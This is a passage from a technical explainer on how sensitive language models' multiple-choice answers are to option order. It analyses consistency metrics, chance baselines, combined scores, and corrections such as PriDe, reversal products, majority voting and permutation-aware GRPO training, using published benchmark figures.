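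The upper limit on accuracy that follows from a consistency rate of 76% is too loose to separate these two. Two right answers to the same question always agree, so the consistency rate is at least the share of pairs in which both answers are right. For m orderings, that share is smallest when every question has the same number of right answers, which gives

consistency rate ≥ A(mA − 1)/(m − 1).

With ten orderings, a rate of 0.76 only rules out accuracies above 0.88.

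Consistency over random seeds predicts accuracy much less well. Its rank correlation with accuracy is only 0.33, mainly because of Qwen-2 7B. This model gave matching answers in 92.5% of pairs, more than any other, but it was right less than half the time. On AGIEval, its consistency over seeds was also the highest, at 95.8%, but its accuracy was 56.2%. When the options were reordered, its consistency fell from 92.5% to 65.9%, and on AGIEval from 95.8% to 72.3%.

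Qwen-2 7B probably gives nearly all its probability to one answer even when that answer is wrong, so random sampling rarely produces a different one. It may also write less reasoning before it answers, which would give sampling fewer chances to change the result. In either case, repeating a prompt only shows how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Reordering the options tests whether the probability stays on the same content when its position changes. An evaluator who wants a hint about accuracy should therefore reorder the options, not just repeat the question.

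Consistency across seeds depends to some extent on how hard the problem is. Nalbandyan and colleagues report that 85% of predictions were identical across seeds on the easiest level of MATH problems, compared with 29.6% on the hardest.

### How much agreement does accuracy alone predict?

Since accurate models agree with themselves more, one might ask whether a model is more consistent than its accuracy would lead us to expect. This calls for a different chance baseline from the 1/K used so far. Imagine a model that is right with probability A on every question and under every ordering, independently each time, and that spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong options. Two of its answers agree if both are right, or if both are wrong and fall on the same wrong option:

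expected agreement = A² + (1 − A)²/(K − 1).

For the ten-question table, with A = 0.725, this baseline is 0.526 + 0.025 = 0.551. Using it instead of 1/K lowers the chance-corrected agreement from 0.644 to (0.733 − 0.551)/(1 − 0.551) = 0.41.

The idea comes from comparisons between different models. Goel and colleagues trace it to Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2020 compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Two unrelated classifiers with 90% accuracy are both right on about 81% of the images, so high raw agreement doesn't show that they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance, but they recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two different mistakes counted as agreement. Goel and colleagues instead counted different wrong options as disagreement, which introduced the division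 by K − 1. They also replaced accuracy with the average probability that each model gives the right option.

The accuracy-based baseline corrects too much when the aim is to measure one model's order dependence. It discounts agreement due to accuracy, which is a distraction when comparing two different models. But one model's answers may agree across orderings mainly because it can identify the correct option. In the earlier example, the model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly under every ordering and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy and consistency rate are both 0.70, and its corrected consistency rate is 0.60 with the 1/K baseline but 0.375 with the accuracy-based one.

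The problem grows as accuracy approaches 1. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions under the four rotations, and each gives 8 wrong answers out of 400. The first answers wrongly under one rotation on each of eight questions, while the second gives the same wrong answer under all four rotations on two questions and answers the rest correctly.

| | Eight single slips | Two stable-wrong questions |
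|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Consistency rate | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Corrected with 1/K | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Corrected with the accuracy-based baseline | −0.01 | 1.00 |

A corrected value near 0 would normally suggest guessing, but here the model is right 98% of the time. The accuracy-based value measures whether errors recur on the same questions, which can help when deciding, for example, whether a majority vote over several orderings would remove them. It doesn't measure how much the order matters, and it requires an answer key.

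The baselines measure different things for the two Llama models. If we treat every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options, the 1/K correction gives about 0.74 for Llama-3.1 70B and 0.73 for Llama-3 70B, so order affects them almost equally. The accuracy-based correction gives 0.57 for Llama-3.1 70B and 0.63 for Llama-3 70B, so Llama-3 70B is somewhat more consistent than we would expect from its lower accuracy, partly because it repeats more of its mistakes.

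### Scores that require consistency and correctness together

Some researchers combine consistency and accuracy in one score by counting a question only if the model gets it right under several orderings. This reduces the credit given for lucky guesses. A model that guesses uniformly on a four-option question is right under one ordering with probability 1/4, under two with probability 1/16, and under four with probability 1/256. If the model can always rule out two wrong options, the probabilities for two and four orderings rise to 1/4 and 1/16, so the score is less effective at excluding guesses based on partial knowledge.

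*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, then averages this score over two shuffles. All ten models scored lower on this measure than on the original benchmark, with relative drops from 6.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 27.2% for Falcon-40B-Instruct. But the score can never exceed the original accuracy, and it falls whenever a model gets a question right in the original order but wrong in a shuffled one. The drops therefore don't show that the models were less accurate on the shuffled versions.

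The size of the drop is more informative. A model that either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among four options would lose accuracy equal to a quarter of its error rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 66.4%, so its predicted loss is 33.6/4 = 8.4 points, which matches the loss in the paper. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the predicted loss is 4.9 points and the actual loss is 5.0. Falcon exceeded its predicted loss by the most, losing 14.9 points instead of 11.3. Removing lucky guesses would therefore produce most of the drop. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with only two versions of Mixtral, 0.2 points apart on the original benchmark, swapping places.

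A majority vote is much more lenient and does not lower the score from guessing, because a uniform guesser is equally likely to favour any option's content and so still scores 1/K. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* uses another version, which counts a question as correct only if more than half of the answers are right. With four answers to a four-option question, a guesser achieves this 5% of the time.

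In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator choose how strict to be. Their minimum-consistency accuracy is the share of questions on which at least a fraction c of the answers are right. In the ten-question table, it is 0.90 for c = 0.25, 0.80 for c = 0.50, 0.70 for c = 0.75 and 0.50 for c = 1.

They tested eight small models, four of them trained on medical texts, with ten reordered versions of each question and greedy decoding. On MedQA, the strictest score changed the ranking:

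| Model | Accuracy, original order | Right under all ten orderings |
|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 0.735 | 0.404 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.703 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.566 | 0.390 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.504 | 0.269 |

Bio-Medical-Llama is almost 14 points more accurate than Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the original order, but it answers fewer questions correctly under all ten orderings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would therefore be the better choice for an application that needs the same correct answer every time. In this case, the strict score provides information that the ordinary score doesn't.

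Like the flip rate, the strict score depends on the number of orderings. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly under each ordering, independently of the others, its chance of being right under all of them is 90% for two orderings, 81% for four and 60% for ten. Strict scores from studies with different numbers of orderings are therefore not comparable.

### Two combined indices that behave unexpectedly

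Cavalin and colleagues also combine the results at all thresholds into one number, the CORE index. They plot the minimum-consistency accuracy against the threshold c and multiply the area under this curve by a measure of how similar its shape is to a perfect model's flat line at 1. The area alone is just the model's average accuracy over the orderings, because a question with a right share of 0.75 adds to the curve at every threshold up to 0.75 and at none above it. In the ten-question table, the area is 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50) = 0.725.

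The similarity measure also equals the average accuracy. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves along the horizontal axis to match them as closely as possible. Here one of the curves is a flat line at 1, which stretching doesn't change, so the distance is the sum of the gaps between the other curve and 1. Rescaling that distance gives 0.725. The CORE index is therefore roughly the square of the average accuracy.

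There is one small difference. Cavalin and colleagues approximate the area by joining the points with straight lines, which for m orderings adds (1 − S)/(2m), where S is the share of questions right under all orderings. The index is then

CORE = A × (A + (1 − S)/(2m)).

This formula reproduces the reported values for all eight models on MMLU-Redux and TruthfulQA to within 0.004. On ARC-Challenge and MedQA, some reported values differ from it by up to 0.08, so the calculation there may have been different. Where the formula holds, the index gives almost no information about consistency beyond what average accuracy provides. The small extra term even gives less consistent models a higher index at the same average accuracy. With ten orderings, a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half has an index of 0.2625, while a model that is right under five of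 the ten orderings on every question has an index of 0.275.

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, an earlier paper from the same group, multiplies ordinary accuracy by the Consistency Index, which is 1 minus the gap between ordinary and strict accuracy. The model in the ten-question table would score 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56. In the paper, this adjustment lowers GPT-4o's score on MedQA from 0.85 to 0.74 and MedLlama3's from 0.74 to 0.32. These drops don't measure order dependence alone, because many of the altered questions also have different wrong options.

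The Consistency Index is based on the difference between a model's ordinary score and the share of questions it gets right in every version, so a weak model can get a high index. A model that was always wrong would get a perfect 1. BioMistral was right in every version of only 11% of the questions, but its ordinary score was just 0.38, so the gap was small and its index was 0.73, well above MedLlama3's 0.44.

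The final score can also fall when a model improves. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B had an ordinary accuracy of 0.72 and a strict accuracy of 0.07, which gives a final score of 0.72 × 0.35 = 0.25. With the same strict accuracy, a lower ordinary accuracy of 0.54 would have given a higher final score of 0.54 × 0.53 = 0.29. Reporting the ordinary and strict accuracy side by side avoids this problem and takes no more space.

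### Can consistency replace an answer key?

Consistency over reordered options is a useful substitute for accuracy when ranking models that differ widely, provided the models answer the same questions under the same orderings. The ranking is only as reliable as the correlations above. It would put Llama-3.1 405B ahead of Llama-3.1 8B with little risk of error. It would not separate two models of similar strength, and it would miss a difference of almost ten points between the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

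Consistency is also not enough to determine how accurate a model is. In two cases with the same consistency rate of 76%, accuracy was 67% in one and 57.5% in the other. The relationship between consistency and accuracy could change on questions that tend to elicit a common misconception.

If a model's answer changes with the order of the options, that is a good reason to check the question. In the ten-question table, the model is right in only 9 of its 16 answers to the questions where its answer changed, compared with 20 of 24 where it stayed the same. But a stable answer can still be wrong, as on question 6, where the model makes the same mistake every time.

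Published figures show that models often choose the same wrong option under different orderings. The share of answer pairs in which both answers are right can't exceed the accuracy, so any agreement beyond that must be on wrong answers. On AGIEval, Qwen-2 7B had a consistency rate of 72.3% over orderings and an accuracy of 55.6%, so the two answers agreed on a wrong option in at least 16.7% of all pairs, or at least 23% of the pairs that agreed. The same calculation with Nalbandyan and colleagues' figures gives at least 16% for Llama-3 70B and 14% for Llama-3.1 405B. The true shares are probably higher, since some right answers would have been paired with wrong ones.

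Testing more orderings can rule out a lucky guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. An evaluator without an answer key can check a random sample of the stable answers by hand. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share that is right with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Checking the answers with a different model takes less work, but is less reliable than it may appear, because Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

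## Does a better score after a correction mean a better model?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make a model's answers depend less on the order of the options, and usually judge them by whether some statistic improves. But a method can improve one statistic and leave another unchanged, and can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. Two corrections that need only the model's letter probabilities show how this happens.

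### Dividing out a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, which assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors:

probability of a letter ∝ preference for that letter × belief in the content shown there.

The method estimates the preference and removes it in four steps:

1. Ask a small share of the questions, for example 5%, under all K rotations.
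2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every content appears at every letter once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average. Any differences between the letters come from the preference.
3. Convert the averages back to probabilities that sum to 1, and average these over the sampled questions.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the average preference for that letter, and choose the largest result.

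No step uses an answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, the method takes 1.15 calls per question.

The weak point is that PriDe applies one average preference to every question. Suppose a model answers three questions with the options "yes" and "no", and on each it gives "yes" a belief of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Its preference for A is 0.7 on the first question, 0.9 on the second and 0.5 on the third, so the average is 0.7. These are its choices with "yes" at A and then with "no" at A:

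| Preference for A | Contents before | Letters before | Contents after PriDe | Letters after PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | yes, no | A, A | yes, yes | A, B |
| 0.9 | yes, no | A, A | yes, no | A, A |
| 0.5 | yes, yes | A, B | no, yes | B, B |

PriDe fixes the first question, undercorrects the second and overcorrects the third. The model chose A five times out of six before the correction and three times out of six after it, so the pooled SD falls from 0.33 to 0, but the flip rate stays at 2/3.

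Something similar happens with real models. On benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that PriDe stopped the answer from changing on 3.5% of questions and made it start changing on 2.7%. They can't say how much of the remaining change comes from preferences that differ between questions and how much from errors in the estimate.

The correction depends on identifying the right letters. When Ok and colleagues assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters before dividing, the positional skew rose by about a third, whereas it fell by about a third with the right letters.

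### Multiplying an ordering by its reversal

Wei and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the options in a given order and once with them reversed. They multiply the two probabilities for each option's text and choose the text with the largest product. On GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points across six benchmarks when they reversed the texts but kept the letters in place.

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, which makes it easy to see what happens to a letter preference. Reversing four options moves the content at A to D and the content at B to C. Each content therefore receives the average of the preferences for two mirrored letters:

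| Preference, in log units | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A over all the others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

The product completely cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D, because the advantage at A matches the disadvantage at D. It does not remove a preference for the outer letters, because an answer at A moves to D and is favoured in both positions. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D.

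Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of known shape to their models' stored scores on MMLU. Adding a steady drift or an alternating preference changed none of the product's answers, but a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed every shape they tried. The models' own preferences mix these shapes, and on four-option benchmarks the product leaves about half of the original preference on average.

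The product also has an advantage over PriDe, because an option must be plausible in both orders to win. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini divided nearly all its probability between "heat" and whichever option was listed as A. If it did the same in the reversed orders, every other option would have a probability near 0 in at least one order of each pair, and the product would choose "heat" all four times.

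### Equal on one score, different on the others

Ok and colleagues compared the two methods on the open-weight models described earlier. They left out the two-option benchmarks, where the only two orderings are reversals of each other, so the product must give the same answer for both. With four options, the rotations and their reversals are eight different orderings. Each of the product's four answers uses a different pair of these, so the answers can still disagree.

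| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced RStd | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.036 | not given |
| Flip rate | | unchanged | −42% | −42% |
| Positional skew | | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range across letters, points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Model pairs whose ranking reverses | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, points | | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
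| Change in stable-wrong share, points | | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

The percentage changes in the flip rate and the skew are average changes in their logarithms, converted to percentages. Ok and colleagues also say that the product reduces the number of questions whose answer changes by about a third. That figure is probably lower than 42% because benchmarks with many changes count for more in it.

Judged only by balanced RStd, the methods are equally good. Judged only by the flip rate, PriDe seems to achieve nothing, although it nearly halves the range of accuracy across letters (the gap between the best and worst letter when every correct answer is placed at the same letter). The pooled SD, which equals the flip rate times the skew, falls by about 32% under PriDe and 56% under the product.

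Ranking reversals matter most to someone comparing models. A pair of models counts as reversed if one is more accurate under some rotation and the other is more accurate under another. PriDe leaves the share of reversed pairs at 15.4%. A likely reason is that correct answers are spread over all the letters in any rotation, so a lean towards A helps on some questions and hurts on others. Removing the lean therefore does little to stop the accuracies from shifting between rotations. The product lowers the share to 10.6% because fewer answers change between rotations.

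Using PriDe before the product narrows the accuracy range further, to 5.3 points, but doesn't reduce the ranking reversals more than the product alone does.

### More stable answers, some of them wrong

The product raises the share of stable-wrong questions by 6.2 points, more than twice as much as it raises accuracy. Ok and colleagues found that the product stops the answer from changing on 15.9% of all questions, and that the answer settles on a wrong option in about two in five of these.

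The other three in five settle on the right option, but accuracy rises less than that share might suggest because the model already answered many of those questions correctly under some orderings. Going from three right answers out of four to all four adds only a quarter of a question to the total, and going from one right answer to none subtracts a quarter.

When the product gives a wrong option, nine times out of ten it is the one the model chose more often than any other across the rotations and their reversals. In about two cases out of five, the model had been wrong under every rotation and had only moved between wrong options. The correction doesn't lower accuracy on those questions, but it removes the changing answers that showed an evaluator without an answer key that something was wrong.

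### A majority vote has no flips by construction

A majority vote over a fixed set of orderings is a simpler correction. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used one to improve accuracy.

The vote gives one answer per question. If the evaluator then records that answer for each ordering in the set, all the recorded answers agree, even if the model's original answers differed. The flip rate, the pooled SD and the balanced RStd are then all 0, and the positional skew is undefined because no question has a changing answer.

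In the ten-question table, a vote that settles ties in favour of the lower-numbered content lowers the flip rate from 0.40 to 0. Accuracy rises from 0.725 to 0.80, and the stable-wrong share rises from 0.10 to 0.20 because question 9 joins question 6 in that group. An evaluator could get the same ten answers with a quarter of the queries by asking each question once, in its original order, and copying the answer four times. The flip rate would also be 0, but that would not be evidence that the model had become less sensitive to order.

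A fair test repeats the vote on new orderings. Suppose a model gives one answer under 18 of a question's 24 orderings and another answer under the other 6, as in an earlier example. A vote over four random orderings gives the usual answer 75% of the time, a tie 22% of the time and the other answer 3.5% of the time. Two votes over different orderings can therefore disagree.

Ok and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the reversal product, using the models for which they had all 24 orderings. The product lowered the flip rate by 9.7 points on the rotations and by an average of 10.5 points on other balanced sets of four orderings. Among the questions that looked stable under the rotations, the answer changed on another set for 4.6% with the correction, compared with 14.6% without it. The gain therefore extends beyond the orderings used to measure it.

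Even a vote that generalises to new orderings may not improve accuracy much. Khan and L took a vote over about four orderings per question, weighting each of Laya's answers by its confidence, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 69.7%. They explain that most of Laya's errors recur under every ordering, so a vote can't remove them.

### Training a model to keep its answer

Another approach is to change the model itself. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats two orderings of the same question as unrelated prompts. Their version, permutation-aware GRPO, puts all 40 replies to a question in one group, with eight replies for each of the four rotations and eight for the reversal.

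Each reply gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It gains another point if its content is the group's single most frequent choice and loses 1 otherwise, so every reply loses a point when two contents tie for most frequent. The score also includes small adjustments for length and format.

| Reply | For correctness | For agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the most frequent choice | +1 | +1 | +2 |
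| Right, but not the most frequent choice | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the most frequent choice | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and not the most frequent choice | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two middle rows show the risk of giving agreement too much weight. Suppose 30 of the 40 replies choose the same wrong option and the other ten are right. Apart from the small adjustments, every reply scores 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If agreement counted double, the wrong replies would score +1 and the right ones −1, and training would push the model towards the wrong answer. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tried the double weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on the three multiple-choice benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than with equal weights, a small loss in the expected direction.

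The paper's main results overstate the effect of the training. They compare an untrained Llama-3.1-8B that answers directly with a trained one that reasons in writing first. A later table gives the untrained model's results with reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the modal shares over all 24 orderings:

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with reasoning | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
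|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 40.0% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 84.2% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU. Most of the rise on GPQA, from 40.0% to 57.2%, comes from reasoning, while most of the rise on ARC-Challenge comes from ordinary GRPO, which has no reward for agreement. The permutation-aware version adds 0.8 to 4.0 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

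The training also covered tasks in which the model judges which of two replies is better. There, a verdict that stays the same in both orders is either right both times or wrong both times, so the published figures reveal how often the model is consistently wrong. In this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B answers directly both before and after permutation-aware training:

| Benchmark | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
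|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% → 85.5% | 22.2% → 69.3% | 3.0% → 16.2% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% → 82.3% | 22.1% → 75.9% | 0.5% → 6.4% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% → 80.1% | 26.2% → 59.8% | 5.3% → 20.3% |

The training helped, since accuracy rose by 9 to 24 points. Most of the new agreement is on correct verdicts, but between a tenth and a third is on wrong ones. After training, a fifth of the RewardBench verdicts are wrong in both orders.

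### Do the gains hold outside the training conditions?

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues took their training questions from MMLU and from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human judgments comparing pairs of replies. They kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered inconsistently. The gains on GPQA and ARC-Challenge therefore show that the effect extends to benchmarks that were not used for training.

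The evidence on new orderings is less direct. The paper gives only the average over all 24 test orderings, five of which appeared in training. When the model answers directly, training raises the modal share by 7 to 14 points. Changing the answers under those five orderings alone could raise it by up to 5/24, or 21 points. The whole gain is unlikely to come from those five, but only a separate score for the other 19 could rule that out.

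Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested two changes that the training never included, moving only the letters and moving each content together with its letter. On PreferenceBench, the trained model's consistency was 87.2% for the usual reordering, 62.8% when only the letters moved and 66.9% when both moved together. On ARC-Challenge, moving only the letters gave higher consistency than the usual reordering (95.6% against 92.9%), but accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.7%. Part of the higher consistency may be due to fewer versions per question. There are no matching results for the untrained model, so the drops may be due to the unusual format rather than a side effect of training.

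A simpler kind of training shuffles the options each time the model sees a question. Khan and L trained Laya this way on 2,818 questions, and its flip rate fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same questions in a fixed order lowered the rate to 11.4%, so most of the fall did not come from shuffling. Across training runs with different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it, so the benefit of shuffling itself is uncertain.

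Testing more orderings makes the improvement look less complete. On the twelve-option questions, the shuffled model's answer changed on 5.9% of questions across six orderings and 10.7% across 24. The untrained model's rates were 26.7% and 35.2%.

Here the steadier answers do come with fewer stable errors. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.3%, and the accuracies Khan and L give for stable questions imply that the share of questions with stable wrong answers fell from about 16% to 10%. However, the same language model wrote the labels for the training and test questions, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's style.

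Khan and L also trained a version of Laya in which every option starts at the same position and the options can't influence one another. Its flip rate was 0.5%, and it changed no answers on the twelve-option questions across 24 orderings. Its accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with shuffling. Nearly all its remaining errors must therefore be stable-wrong, meaning that the model picks the same wrong option whatever the order.

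### When two statistics disagree

On JudgeBench, another test of verdicts between two replies, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compared their training method, permutation-aware GRPO, with UniBias, which switches off parts of a model that favour certain labels. UniBias had the lowest RStd of all the methods, 0.050 against 0.092 for permutation-aware GRPO. Yet its verdicts agreed across the two orders on only 23.0% of the pairs, compared with 58.3% for permutation-aware GRPO and the 50% expected from random guessing. These figures suggest that the model with UniBias still followed position on most pairs, choosing the first reply on some and the second on others, so that the preferences cancelled out in the overall score.

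Whether PriDe appears to reduce bias also depends on the statistic. According to Ok and colleagues, Guda and colleagues found in 2025 that it lowered RStd on average but raised two other measures of bias. One of these compares how often the model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct.

Such disagreements also arise when nobody has tried to correct order sensitivity. Developers often release a base model, trained only to predict text, together with a version trained further to follow instructions. Ok and colleagues compared the pooled SD and the flip rate of such pairs on each benchmark. The two statistics moved in opposite directions in 15.9% of the comparisons where both changes were statistically clear, and in 30.1% of all comparisons.

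The further training usually lowers the flip rate, but the answers that still change can favour certain letters more strongly. Suppose a base model has a flip rate of 0.40 and a positional skew of 0.05, and further training changes these to 0.25 and 0.10. The pooled SD rises from 0.020 to 0.025, even though the answer changes on 15 fewer questions in every hundred.
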